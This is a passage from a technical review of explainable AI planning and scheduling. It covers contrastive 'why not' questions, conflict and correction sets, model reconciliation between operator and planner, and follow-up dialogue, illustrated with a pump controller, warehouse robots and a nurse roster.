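To prevent this, Krarup and colleagues wrote a stricter translation in which the required action has to contribute to a goal. It uses a second copy of every fact to track the action's effects through later actions, and requires at least one goal to depend on those effects. In the resulting plan, Tom put pallet 1 down on shelf 4 and picked it up again on the way to shelf 6. The plan now took 29 minutes, and setting up the shelf was still pointless, because the plan would remain valid without the setup, unloading and reloading. A user who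 saw only this plan might conclude that using shelf 4 adds nine minutes, without realizing that it serves no purpose.

### What the second search costs

Krarup and colleagues measured the extra planning time on 12 standard problems about space-station crews, lifts and stacks of crates. They generated ten random questions of each form for each problem, 840 in all, and gave the planner three minutes per question, or six for one hard problem. On every problem, the median question added less than four seconds to the time the planner needed to find its first plan. Some questions changed the planning time much more. On the hard crate problem, which originally took 245 seconds, banning one action added 117 seconds, while replacing another let the planner finish almost immediately.

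These medians leave out 86 questions, about one in ten, for which the planner found no plan in time. Questions that banned an action failed most often, in 30 of 120 cases. Questions that replaced an action never failed, probably because the planner only has to solve the rest of the problem. The researchers also excluded any question whose foil was provably impossible, so the test doesn't measure how long an operator would wait to learn that. They conclude that the delay doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, but they base this on a test for differences, which can't show that two sets of times are equal.

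Constraints can also accumulate as an operator asks more questions. In a second experiment, the researchers added up to 12 random constraints, one at a time, to each of 30 problems. With five minutes for each step, the planner found plans that satisfied all 12 constraints for 20 of the problems, but it had failed on three by the fifth constraint. When a problem became much harder, the cause was usually a single constraint rather than the growing number of them.

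Some hypothetical plans were better than the originals. One replacement on the hard crate problem cut the plan length from 256 to 171. This can happen because the planner doesn't guarantee the best plan, and a constraint may steer it away from a poor part of the search. An operator who objected to such a plan was right. But the planner may also find only a poor plan that includes the operator's foil, which makes a good foil look bad. "Your alternative would take 3.5 minutes longer" is therefore certain only if each plan is the best possible under its own constraints.

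### Penalties as reasons

A scheduler with soft constraints can give reasons as well as penalties, because each penalty belongs to a particular rule. Merhout and Inclezan's nurse scheduler has 20 soft rules, 18 of them about individual nurses' preferences. Each rule has an English sentence. A manager fills in a question template, the program turns the question into a one-line constraint, and the solver searches for a new roster. The program then prints the sentence for each rule the new roster breaks.

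One example concerns Zelda, a nurse who prefers day shifts and wants her first weekly day off to be a Saturday. The roster gives her both. The manager asks why she is off on Saturday, February 3, the 34th day of the year, and the program adds this line:

`:- assigned(zelda, 34, weekly_day_off).`

In answer set programming, a line like this rules out every solution in which the statement is true. The new roster has a penalty of 3 for ignoring Zelda's wish to be off on Saturdays, so the program gives that wish as the reason. The reason is sound because the program assigns weekly days off to the same weekday throughout the month, so if Zelda worked that Saturday, she could not have Saturdays off.

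The other example is about Howard, who has no preferences on file. The manager asks why he did not get the day shift on February 8, and the program adds:

`:- not assigned(howard, 39, day).`

This rules out every roster in which Howard does not work that shift. Any penalty must now come from the effect on his colleagues, so the solver has to check all their preferences to find out whether a roster can accommodate the change. This search was too large to finish. The program stops if five seconds pass without a new roster and uses the latest one it has. In that roster, Yanni, who prefers day shifts, works the night shift on February 8. The program's output is that if Howard had the day shift, "all possible schedules would violate policies", with Yanni's preference as an example.

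The solver had not proved this. It had found a roster that broke a rule, then run out of time. There could have been another roster that gave Howard the day shift and broke no rules, in which case there was no reason to refuse him. The program adds that other rosters may break different rules, but this still implies that every roster breaks one. An accurate answer would be that in the best roster found so far, Yanni would have to work a night shift.

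Since the original roster had no penalties, the program could check its claim by asking the solver for any roster that gives Howard the day shift and also has none. If the solver proved that no such roster exists, the answer would be correct as written. If it found one, the manager could simply offer Howard the shift. The same check would settle Howard's earlier question about his night shift on February 2, where the difficulty was that other rosters might have been equally good. (When the original roster does have penalties, the program should subtract them before giving reasons, because a rule that both rosters break equally doesn't separate them.)

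Merhout and Inclezan showed the two explanations to 12 people. Nine said Zelda's explanation made sense on first reading, and nine said the same of Howard's. Eight thought Zelda's contained the right amount of information, compared with seven for Howard's. Five wanted more information about Howard, and one participant wrote that the explanation should include all the reasons instead of the note at the end. The researchers describe no comparison group, and they asked participants to rate their own understanding but didn't test it. The survey therefore can't show whether anyone took "all possible schedules" literally.

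### When tasks, times and routes affect one another

In a team of robots, moving one task to another robot can change the timing of other tasks. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore constrains only the part of the solution that the operator questions. The operator assigns a task to a different robot, and the software works out a new schedule and new routes. It then reports which task assignments changed and any times that differ by more than 10%.

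In one rescue scenario, the operator assigns a pile of debris to a dump truck instead of an ambulance, which lengthens the mission from 45.6 to 63.4 minutes. The dump truck takes much longer to deal with the debris. One of the ambulance's other tasks also takes 45% longer, even though the ambulance still does it. A comparison limited to the debris would not have shown this second delay.

The explanation also gives the speeds that account for the difference, 40 meters per second for the ambulance and 4 for the dump truck. The researchers had deliberately entered a false speed for the ambulance, whose real speed was 8. So the foil was better than the software calculated, and the operator could see why.

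Schneider and colleagues compared their explanations with another contrastive method, which listed changes in time but not the robots' capabilities. In a study with 22 people, those who saw the capabilities corrected 62.7% of the errors in the input data, while the others corrected 29.5%. Seeing the capabilities did not make people better at judging whether the final solution was correct. The study suggests that a comparison helps people correct more errors if it shows the data behind the numbers, but it does not provide evidence that this helps them decide when to stop checking.

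With routes, an operator may be unable to draw a valid alternative. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues give the example of a robot reaching for a handle. The user wants to know why it didn't approach from the front and enters a few positions to sketch that path, but following it would make the robot bump into something behind it. The program finds a similar path without the collision, asks whether the user meant that one, and explains that the original path has a lower cost. The user therefore learns about the approach they cared about, not just about the collision in their sketch.

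### When the foil is impossible

In the pump example, suppose the program adds the constraint that the controller must open the bypass. R4 still makes the bypass unavailable while the lock is on, so there is no solution, and a solver may report only that. The operator already knew the controller had not opened the bypass, and now needs to know what prevents it. Krarup and colleagues leave such cases unexplained. In their warehouse, the user who wanted Tom to load pallet 2 would learn that no plan exists, but not why. Both robots would be holding pallets with no shelf ready to put them on, and a robot can't set up a shelf while holding a pallet.

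The system must also distinguish a foil that is impossible from one that is only hard to find. For the pump, the solver can check every possibility at once. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, studies systems such as vehicles, which combine discrete decisions with continuous change. This case is much harder because no general procedure can decide, for every such planning problem, whether a solution exists, so a failed search doesn't prove that there is no plan. Sarwar therefore uses a separate method to try to prove that no plan exists within set bounds.

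Brandão and colleagues make a similar distinction for routes. In one example, a planner given ten seconds missed the path that the user expected around the left of a table. It found that path when given 30 seconds, so the explanation was that it had needed more time. When repeated attempts from different starting points all fail, another of their programs reports that the problem is "unfeasible or hard", which is accurate but less satisfying than a definite answer.

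### Conflicts and corrections

Once a system has established that a foil is impossible, it can look for the requirements that clash with it. Planning researchers use two kinds of set for this:

- A **conflict** is a set of goals that cannot all be met together, although leaving out any one of them would make the rest achievable.
- A **correction** is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, although removing only some of them would not be enough.

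Their technical names are minimal unsolvable subset and minimal correction set. "Minimal" means nothing in the set is unnecessary, so one conflict may still be larger than another.

Fouilhé and colleagues, whose conversational planner uses both kinds of set, illustrate them with a family's afternoon. The parents want to go shopping (S), cook dinner (C) and take the children to a sports match (M). Cooking and the match both take place in the evening, and there is time for only one, so the conflict is {C, M}. All three goals together are also impossible, but {S, C, M} is not a conflict because cooking and the match would still be incompatible without shopping. The corrections are {C} and {M}, since dropping either dinner or the match lets the family do everything else.

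The conflict explains why the family can't do everything, and the corrections are ways to resolve it. If the current plan includes shopping and the match, the answer to "Why aren't we cooking dinner?" is that cooking clashes with the match. The answer to "How could we cook dinner?" is that the family would have to miss the match.

The pump fits the same pattern if we treat "open the bypass" and "keep the lock on" as requirements and leave everything else fixed. They form a conflict, and giving up either one is a correction. But the operator should not treat the lock as optional, so the designer might make it fixed too. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) calls requirements that no correction may remove "hard". With the lock fixed, the only correction left is to give up on opening the bypass, which is what we want.

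However, making the lock a hard constraint also removes it from the conflict, much as Mallinger's fixed list removed it from the explanation. The conflict then contains only "open the bypass", which is now impossible on its own. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) calls sets that lose members this way "partial". To explain the clash, the program should keep the lock fixed when computing corrections but include it when searching for the conflict.

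### How the two kinds of set are related

A program that has found all the conflicts can work out the corrections from them. The corrections are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, which are the sets of goals that include at least one member of each conflict and have no unnecessary members. Likewise, the conflicts are the minimal hitting sets of the corrections.

The family has only one conflict, which makes the relation look trivial. Suppose shopping also clashes with the match, so that the conflicts are {C, M} and {S, M}. Dropping the match resolves both. If the family keeps the match, they have to drop both dinner and shopping, because each clashes with it. The corrections are therefore {M} and {C, S}. Conversely, a set that includes a member of each correction needs M and either C or S, which gives the original two conflicts.

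This works because every impossible set of goals contains at least one conflict. Removing at least one goal from every conflict is therefore both necessary and sufficient to make the remaining goals achievable together.

The number of sets can grow quickly. The main task in Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment had only 19 goals but 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. To avoid overwhelming the user, a system can report one conflict at a time, like the one described in *The KB paradigm and its application to interactive configuration* (2016). After resolving it, the user can ask for another explanation if the choices still clash. This keeps each answer short, but a user who gives something up to resolve one conflict may later find that a different choice would have resolved several at once. In the family's case, someone who drops dinner after hearing about {C, M} then learns about {S, M}, although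 missing the match would have resolved both.

### Rules that depend on something being absent

The hitting-set relation assumes that removing a requirement never creates a new problem. This holds for a planner's goals, because any plan that meets three goals also meets any two of them. The assumption can fail for the facts and rules of an answer set program, where a conclusion may depend on something being absent, so removing a fact may cause a contradiction.

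Two additions to the knowledge base in the pump example can show this. Rule T rejects every solution unless a gas test is on record, and fact G states that one is. The operator still requires the controller to open the bypass (B) while the lock is on (L). We assume that a correction may remove any of these four items but must leave the rest of the program unchanged.

The real conflict is still {B, L}. The gas test is on record, so T is satisfied, and dropping either B or L makes the program consistent. But a search for the smallest inconsistent sets would also find {T}, because T without G rejects every solution. Each hitting set would then have to include T, giving the corrections {T, B} and {T, L}. The operator would be told that resolving the conflict requires giving up the gas-test rule, which is not part of it.

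*Strong Inconsistency in Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Thimm and Ulbricht, 2017) solves this problem with a stricter definition. A set is strongly inconsistent if it stays inconsistent whatever else we add to it from the knowledge base. {T} fails this test because adding G makes it consistent. {B, L} passes because neither T nor G removes the clash between the bypass and the lock. This leaves {B, L} as the only conflict, which gives the correct hitting sets, {B} and {L}. Brewka and colleagues prove that the relation holds in any logic under this definition.

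## When operator and system disagree about the situation

Opening the bypass conflicts with the maintenance lock only if the lock is on. Suppose a technician removed the lock an hour ago while the operator watched. The operator asks why the controller shut the pump instead of opening the bypass, and the controller's explanation is that the lock is on. This explanation is correct by the controller's own rules, but the operator knows the lock is off.

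The operator then asks why the controller treats the lock as on. The answer has to come from the history of the stored entry, which shows that someone recorded the lock at 8:10 and nobody has recorded its removal. The operator enters the removal, the engine runs again, and the controller now proposes opening the bypass.

This time the knowledge base was out of date. On another day the operator could be wrong, for example because a second technician has put the lock back on. Operator and controller may also differ over a rule, if the operator thinks a supervisor can authorize the use of a locked bypass, or over a goal, if the operator wants to finish the current batch first. (An operator who has only misunderstood the answer needs a clearer one.)

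### Changing the operator's model

The best-known method starts from the case where the operator is wrong. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected that planners explained their plans only in terms of their own model, their description of the actions, the current situation and the goal. An operator with a different model may find such an explanation useless. The paper therefore treats an explanation as a set of changes to the operator's model.

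Let R be the planner's model and H the operator's. Write cost(π, M) for the cost of a plan π in model M, counting a plan that doesn't work as infinitely expensive, and best(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in M. A plan needs explaining when two things are true:

- cost(π, R) = best(R), so no plan is cheaper in the planner's model.
- cost(π, H) > best(H), so the operator sees a cheaper one.

The explanation is the smallest set of changes E for which cost(π, H + E) = best(H + E). Each change adds or removes one item, such as a condition of an action, and must make H agree with R about that item.

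Their example is a Fetch robot, a wheeled robot with one arm, which can topple if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. It has to carry a block to another place. The two models differ in three ways:

| Statement | Planner's model | Operator's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Driving requires a tucked arm | Yes | No |
| 2. Driving requires a lowered torso | Yes | No |
| 3. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso | Yes | No |

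The robot plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. If every action costs 1, this plan costs 4. The operator expects the robot to skip the tucking, which would reduce the cost to 3. Giving the operator statement 1 is enough, because every plan in the operator's changed model then includes tucking. Neither of the other statements would work alone. With only statement 2, the operator would think the robot had to crouch, a separate action that lowers the torso. With only statement 3, the operator would still see no reason to tuck the arm.

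This explanation can stop working if the operator later learns statement 2 but not statement 3, because the robot's plan would then seem to lack a crouch. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define explanations that stay valid whatever else the operator learns about the planner's model. For the Fetch robot they give statements 2 and 3, but an operator who knows only these would think that crouching works just as well as tucking. Statements 1 and 3 form an equally short explanation that also stays valid, and they rule out crouching. The definition does not favor either pair, but an operator who asks "Why not just crouch?" needs statements 1 and 3.

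The 2020 survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* mentions a study in which users valued formally equivalent changes differently. Sarwar reports that participants in other studies, which used maps to present planning problems, understood explanations of this kind and considered them necessary.

To find the smallest set, the program adds changes to the operator's model and runs a planner to check each result. The search slows as the models diverge. On four block-stacking problems, it took 2 to 19 seconds when the models differed in three ways, but between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The share of differences the operator needs to hear also varies. With ten differences, one to three changes were enough in two of the test domains. In a third, which had only five differences, the operator needed to hear four or all five.

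Sarwar also questions whether explanations require the best plan, and points out that no general procedure can find it for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous change. Krarup and colleagues avoid this requirement by letting the operator add constraints to the planner's problem instead of changing the operator's model. This suits an operator who understands the task but wants something else from it.

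### When the operator's model is unknown

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the program has a full copy of the operator's model and the operator can work out the best plan as well as a planner can. Sreedharan, Madhusoodanan and colleagues drop both assumptions in *Plan Explanation Through Search in an Abstract Model Space*. They assume instead that the operator's model is the planner's with some details left out, so the operator may lack information but has no false beliefs.

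In their example, a Mars rover has to take a rock sample. Sampling requires a battery level above 75%, so the rover plans to drive to its lander, recharge, and then drive to the rock. The operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The operator may be unaware of any of four details: three battery thresholds (25%, 50% and 75%) and whether the rover's store is full. That allows up to 16 possible operator's models. The program narrows them down as follows:

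1. It discards every model in which the foil would fail, because the operator presumably thinks the foil works. This rules out the models that include the 75% condition.
2. Among the remaining models, it keeps the least detailed.
3. It adds back the cheapest set of details that makes the foil fail in all of those.

The program doesn't have to identify the operator's actual model, because an explanation that refutes the foil for someone who knows very little also refutes it for someone who knows more. Here, the explanation only has to include the requirement that the battery level be above 75% for sampling, and can leave out the other thresholds and the store.

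Under these assumptions, one detail is always enough to refute a single foil, since a detail that doesn't refute a foil by itself adds nothing in combination with others. When the operator raises several foils, the program must find the set of details that refutes them all with the fewest changes for the operator to absorb. Deciding whether a set of a given size can refute them all is NP-complete. A faster program repeatedly adds the detail that refutes the most remaining foils per change. In tests with four foils at a time, the best explanations contained about two details on average. In a domain about satellites, the faster program's explanations required 1.4% more changes than the best ones and took less than a third of the time to compute.

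In a demonstration with a robot putting away groceries, the foil reveals how much detail a person needs. The robot asks a human to help put a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A novice asks why the robot doesn't do it alone and learns that the shelf is out of reach. An expert suggests gripping the jar near the bottom and learns that this grip would make the arm hit the table.

Sreedharan and colleagues did not test the explanations on people. Their method would suit a pump operator who had never heard of maintenance locks, but not the one who saw the technician remove the lock, because that operator isn't missing a detail and has a more accurate model than the controller does.

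### Using a partial alternative in RADAR-X

*RADAR-X*, the planning interface for fire emergencies, needs a copy of the commander's model but accepts a foil that covers only part of a plan. In the main example, a fire chief wants to send small engines, send big engines, post on social media, and then speak to the press. In the planner's model, the two kinds of engine cannot go out together, and the chief cannot speak to the press after posting.

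The program takes this foil to represent every plan that contains the four actions in that order. It looks for the smallest set of changes to the chief's model that makes all such plans impossible. One change is enough, and the chief learns that posting on social media rules out speaking to the press. This refutes the foil but leaves out the clash between the engines, so if the chief drops the post and tries again, the new foil will also fail. A shorter paper on RADAR-X describes the explanation as a multi-step procedure in which users can raise further foils after each answer.

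The rule about the press is doubtful. The paper justifies it on the grounds that journalists will pick up the news from social media. That makes a press statement unnecessary but not impossible, and an experienced chief might have good reasons to make one anyway. The program would still present the rule as something the chief had failed to understand.

When the foil is possible but more expensive, the program gives the difference in cost and lets the chief choose it anyway. When the foil is impossible, it still contains evidence of what the chief wants. The interface has three ways to turn that evidence into a new plan:

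| Method | What the chief sees | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Closest plan | One plan that keeps as much of the foil as possible | It keeps the small engines and the press statement |
| Conflicts | Each set of clashing actions, from which the chief removes one | Two choices, one about engines and one about publicity |
| Largest workable parts | Every largest part of the foil that fits into a plan | Four options, each with one kind of engine and one kind of publicity |

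The closest plan takes the least effort, but may keep the actions the chief cares about least. The other two methods avoid this by getting the chief's input. Each took about 30 seconds on this foil, and the explanation took 51 seconds. Both methods search subsets of the foil, and each added action doubles the number of subsets, so a long foil could take much longer.

The researchers also ran a study with 35 students, who chose a plan for a delivery problem and then saw a different one from the system. The researchers had withheld two pieces of information, so the system's plan was invalid according to the description the students had read. Of the 32 students who asked for an explanation, 12 (38%) asked why the system had not suggested the plan they had chosen. The other 20 (62%) asked why it had suggested its plan rather than any other.

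Students who asked about their own plan received one missing piece of information, then the other if they asked again. The rest received both at once. The paper reports that 83% of those who received the information in two steps accepted the system's plan, compared with 42% of those who received it together. The researchers suggest that too much information at once may be hard to take in. But the students chose their own question, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The 42% figure may not cover the whole group, because no whole number of people out of 20 comes to 42%. And the study measured acceptance, which isn't the same as understanding.

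### Tracing the disagreement to its source

A system can also find out where the models differ by talking to the operator. Dennis and Oren designed such a dialogue for BDI agents, using a simplified language in which each plan has conditions, a priority, and at most one action. Each side has its own version of what happened, including which plans the agent had, how it ranked them and what it perceived at each moment.

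One side begins by asking why the agent did or didn't do something at a particular time. The two sides then trace the action back to the plan that produced it, the plan to the beliefs that allowed it, and each belief to the perception or earlier plan behind it. At each step the other side can accept the answer, question it or offer a different account. They find the disagreement when one side has a plan the other lacks, when they rank two plans differently, or when they have recorded different perceptions.

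In one example, a rover stops at a waypoint instead of driving on to its drilling site. The questioner expected it to continue and names the plan it should have used, which has three conditions: the rover is at the waypoint, it has the goal of moving on, and the terrain is safe. The rover accepts the first two but disputes the third, because it had perceived at time 15 that the terrain was no longer safe. In another example, a robot at a nuclear waste site inspects barrels instead of a wall. Both sides agree that either inspection was possible, but the dialogue shows that the questioner ranked the wall higher while the robot ranked the two equally.

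Dennis and Oren prove four things about the dialogue:

- Whenever a question or claim is still open, the other side has a legal reply.
- Every dialogue ends, because the answers lead to earlier and earlier moments and the run has a beginning.
- The number of moves grows at most polynomially with the number of plans and the size of their conditions.
- If the two sides disagree about which action the agent took at some moment, there is a dialogue that reaches the source of the disagreement.

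Despite the last result, a dialogue can fail to find the source of the disagreement. A participant who accepts something too early can miss it, and one who questions everything can go through many irrelevant points. Dennis and Oren therefore add a strategy in which each side questions only what it disagrees with, and does so whenever the rules allow. Even then, one dialogue may find only one of several disagreements.

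The proofs also assume that both participants reason flawlessly from their own versions of events, but people forget beliefs and overlook rules. The published dialogues were between two software agents, one labelled "human". Dennis and Oren picked these examples from many because they made intuitive sense.

Finding the source of the disagreement doesn't settle who is right. Dennis and Oren describe the agent's record as correct, so if the questioner's account differs from it, the questioner has made an error. The record is correct about what the agent perceived, but the perception may be wrong. In the pump example, the dialogue would end with the 8:10 entry contradicting the operator's own observation. Dennis and Oren don't say what the participants should then do about their beliefs.

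*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a dialogue in which the user asks about a decision, the system supports it with an argument, and each side can offer counterarguments. The user ends the dialogue by declaring that they understand, which doesn't commit them to agreeing. Formally, the dialogue changes the user's picture of the information the system holds. The pump operator can accept that the controller has an entry for the lock, and see why it shut the pump, while remaining certain that the lock is off.

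### Who should give way

Model reconciliation resolves disagreements in the planner's favor, because it only allows changes that bring the operator's model closer to the planner's. If the planner's entry for the lock is outdated, the explanation will contradict the operator's true belief. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this restriction, a planner could deceive the operator by justifying its plan with statements that contradict its own model. They also mention that the operator could negotiate a change to the planner's model, but they don't develop a method for this.

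*Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (2026), a paper on helping people who act on false beliefs, makes the same assumption. Its instructions to a language model describe the expert's version of a cooking task as the ground truth and the student's as flawed, for example because the student has mistaken an onion for a tomato. The assumption is reasonable in an exercise whose rules are known, and probably also for how a machine works, since the Fetch robot's designers know when it will topple. It is much less reasonable for the current state of a plant, where the operator may have seen something that nobody has recorded.

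Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, allow changes to both the user's and the robot's model of the situation. Their wheelchair-mounted robot arm helps people with severe motor impairments. If the robot won't open a drawer because its model lists the drawer as already open, the user can reply, "But the drawer is actually closed!" The program then overwrites the entry and recalculates which actions are possible. If the robot has failed to detect an object, the program first looks for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't help, the program adds the object to the model, and the user steers the arm towards it to supply its position.

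Users can correct only the robot's information about the current scene. Teaching it a new kind of object or a new skill often requires an expert, so the program explains what is missing but does not supply it.

A factory planner in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) also accepts reports from users. When a user reported that a conveyor was defective, the software removed the conveyor's capability from the knowledge base and found a plan that used other equipment. A person has to approve every change. In one test, the software sometimes proposed making an unsolvable task solvable by setting the destination of a transport step to its starting point. The repaired model was consistent, but the resulting plan no longer moved anything. A user who approved the change because the planner now found a solution would have defeated the purpose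 of the task.

Disagreements about rules need different treatment, because a rule affects many future decisions. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks whether police may share or process personal data under European law. One of its rules prohibits processing sensitive data, such as health records, by default. Another permits it when it is strictly necessary, safeguards are in place and certain other conditions are met. A third rule gives the permission priority when both apply. If the builders had forgotten the third rule, the software would conclude that the same action was both permitted and prohibited.

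In such a case the software shows the user the conflicting rules and prompts the user to choose which should prevail. It stores the answer as a temporary rule and submits it to a legal expert for validation. This lets the user fill a gap that the builders missed. But the user may be the officer who wants to share the data, and so have an interest in the answer. The designers of such a system therefore have to decide whether the temporary rule can affect a real case before the expert approves it.

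Often the software reaches no conclusion because the user has left something out. When this happens, it ranks the applicable rules by how many conditions it could check before one failed, and prompts the user about the conditions that were not met. This could have prevented the original problem with the pump. The controller could have prompted the user to confirm whether the lock was still on before shutting the pump down, since the lock was the only condition keeping the bypass closed.

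The operator's reply would still need checking. Once someone changes the entry to "off", the controller will open the bypass whether or not the lock is off, and a mistake could injure a technician. A wrong entry for a kitchen drawer does far less harm. The pump's designers could let the operator dispute the entry at any time, but require the technician who fitted the lock to confirm its removal and keep the pump shut until then. They could let the operator decide alone whether to finish a batch, as long as the pressure stayed within safe limits. If the operator thought a supervisor should be able to authorize using a locked bypass, the controller could pass the proposal to whoever maintains the safety rules but should not act on it in the meantime.

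## Answering follow-up questions after an unsatisfying explanation

The operator who had watched the technician remove the lock rejected the controller's explanation because it relied on an outdated entry. But an explanation can also disappoint when everything in it is true. What the system should do next depends on what was wrong with the answer:

| What was wrong | What the operator might say next | What the system should do |
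|---|---|---|
| It addressed the wrong foil | "I know the pressure was high. Why not the bypass?" | Switch to the new foil and work out a new answer |
| It used an unknown term | "What's a maintenance lock?" | Define the term, then return to the explanation |
| The reason was too shallow | "Why does the lock matter?" | Find what justifies the rule |
| The operator doesn't believe a premise | "But the lock is off." | Show where the entry came from and let the operator dispute it |
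| The operator has different priorities | "I'd rather save the batch than keep the pressure down." | Add the preference to the problem, if that is safe, and compare the results |
| It contained too much detail | "Just tell me what's stopping the bypass." | Give only the difference and keep the rest available |

An operator who disputes the lock's state, or who would rather save the batch, has probably understood the explanation, and repeating it more clearly would only annoy them. The pump controller has no rule about batches, so it can only answer that it can't take the batch into account when an operator wants to save it.

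Too much detail is harder to notice than too little, because an operator may stop reading instead of complaining. It is safest to start with a short answer and let the operator ask for more.

Short replies are also hard to interpret. Suppose the controller explains that it couldn't open the bypass because the maintenance lock was on, and the operator asks, "Why?" They may want to know why the lock is on, why a lock keeps the bypass closed, or why the pressure had to come down at all. The answer to the first question is in the history of the stored entry, the second in a record of why someone wrote R4, and the third in R1.

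### Planning an explanation and keeping the plan

The Explainable Expert Systems project worked on this problem in the late 1980s. It used a design history, which recorded how each piece of advice followed from general principles. *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) described a companion component that kept a similar record of each explanation, so the system could use it to interpret the user's reaction.

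The component planned its text much as a planner chooses actions, except that its goals concerned the user. Paris describes the process, which had five steps:

1. The expert system or a user's question sets a goal, such as that the user should know a certain concept or want to carry out a certain action.
2. The planner looks in a library of strategies for ones that can achieve this goal. Each strategy has conditions for its use, one essential subgoal, and sometimes additional subgoals that may be optional.
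3. If several strategies fit, the planner chooses between them based on what the user knows, what the conversation has already covered, how specific each strategy is, and whether it requires guesses about the user.
4. The planner breaks the subgoals down until each is a single act, such as informing or recommending, which another program turns into English. If a sentence would contain a concept the user doesn't know, the planner adds a subgoal to explain it.
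5. The planner stores the resulting tree of goals, called the text plan, along with its guesses about the user and the strategies it could have used instead.

In the published example, a user wants a program that is easier to maintain, and the system recommends replacing setq with setf. The goal of the recommendation is for the user to want to make this change. The strategy also includes two optional subgoals, persuading the user and making sure they know how to make the change, but the planner skips both.

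When the user asks "Why?", the planner adopts the goal of persuading them. It searches the design history for goals served by replacing setq with setf and finds six, ranging from applying this particular change to improving the program in general. Because the user has asked for maintainability, the planner assumes that they share that goal and the more general one of improving the program. It chooses maintainability, the more specific of the two, to avoid explaining steps the user already understands. The system then replies that it is trying to make the program easier to maintain by applying changes that have this effect, and that this replacement is one of them.

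### The second "Why?" and "Huh?"

That answer doesn't explain much, and the user asks "Why?" again. The question could mean at least three things:

- Why does replacing setq with setf make the program easier to maintain?
- Why use changes of this kind to make it easier to maintain?
- Why make the program easier to maintain at all?

MYCIN would have chosen the last interpretation, because it responded to each WHY by moving up to the next goal. That answer would have been useless here, since the user had just asked for better maintainability. Most people would take the question to be about the last thing they heard. The planner does the same by consulting the stored text plan, which shows that the previous answer ended by saying that replacing setq with setf improves maintainability. It therefore explains that setf is more general than setq, because it can assign a value to any "generalized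 variable".

The user asks what a generalized variable is, and the system defines it as a storage location that any accessor function can name. The user replies, "Huh?" The text plan records that the goal was for the user to know this concept and that the planner tried to achieve it with a definition. The planner keeps the goal but switches to examples, and the system answers that the two parts of a Lisp pair, called car and cdr, are generalized variables. Without the text plan, the system could not have told what "Huh?" referred to or which strategy had failed.

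The same planner could have given most of this information at once. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, show a text plan that recommends the replacement, contrasts setf with setq, and defines "generalized variable" without waiting for a question. Of the many differences between the two commands in the knowledge base, the planner selects how generally each can be used, because this affects maintainability. When the proposed action and the foil differ in several ways, the user's goal can therefore help decide which difference to mention, which partly solves one of the problems Lipton left open.

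Whether the long answer is better than a short one with follow-ups depends partly on how much information the system has about the user. The planner marks its guesses because its model of the user may be incomplete or wrong. If a guess turns out to be false, the system can identify which part of the explanation to reconsider.

In the pump example, the planner's method of interpreting "Why?" would only narrow down what the operator meant. If the last sentence was about the lock, the planner could rule out the question of why the pressure had to come down, but it would still have to choose between why the lock is on and why a lock keeps the bypass closed. It could answer both here by saying that someone recorded the lock at 8:10 and that moving the bypass could injure a technician working on it. If the answers were longer, it would be better to ask the operator which question they meant.

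Moore and Paris left open how long a system should remember a conversation and whether it can ever forget parts of the conversation. This would matter in a plant that runs in shifts. If the planner doesn't define "maintenance lock" in the afternoon because it explained the term in the morning, its explanation may be useless to the operator who has just taken over.

The project's strategies were general enough for developers to reuse many of them in expert systems for computer network faults, space station faults, and cardiac care. It is much less clear how well they worked for users. Cawsey (1995), reviewing Moore's book *Participating in Explanatory Dialogues*, recommended it but noted that it did not discuss evaluating the system. Cawsey also criticized the assumption that adapting explanations to the user must make them work better, and added that most researchers in the field, Cawsey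 included, had the same weakness. The replies in the published dialogue are real output from the program, but they don't show that a confused user would have understood the examples better than the definition.

### Pointing at the part in question

A typed follow-up can be hard to interpret because it may refer to both the subject and the explanation. For example, "What did you mean about the lock?" refers to both a piece of equipment and an earlier sentence. In *Pointing*, Moore and Swartout (1990) avoided much of this difficulty by letting users point at the part of the explanation they wanted clarified.

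Letting users point to part of an explanation also depends on the text plan. When a user clicks on "maintenance lock", the software can use the plan to find the goal those words served and what it assumed the user knew about them. If a programmer had written the explanation in advance, the software would have only the two words to work from.

A click alone doesn't show what the operator wants. They may need a definition of the lock, a reason for the rule, or a way to report that the lock is off. A pump interface could show these options in a short menu beside the clicked words and let the operator enter something else.

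Links can also control the amount of detail. Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, proposed linking explanations to the deeper knowledge behind the rules, so that users could decide how much to read. In the pump example, the first answer would mention only the lock. A click would show R4, and another would show the safety principle behind it. An operator who only wanted to know what was blocking the bypass could stop at the first answer.

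### When each answer is a new plan

Follow-up questions work differently when the answer is a hypothetical plan, because the user can object to any step in it. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) presents software that answers each question with a hypothetical plan. The user can then question that plan or go back to an earlier one. The software wraps around the user's existing planner, since someone responsible for an expensive or dangerous operation may not trust explanations from a different planner.

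The example is a variant of the warehouse with the robots Tom and Jerry. Pallet 2 is at shelf 6 and has to go to shelf 1. In the original plan, Tom is at shelf 6 but leaves without the pallet, and Jerry delivers it later. A user asks why Tom didn't pick it up, looks at the resulting plan, then asks, "Wait, shouldn't Tom have taken the pallet to its destination?"

| Plan | New constraint | What happens to pallet 2 | Total time |
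|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Tom leaves it, and Jerry delivers it | 20.0 |
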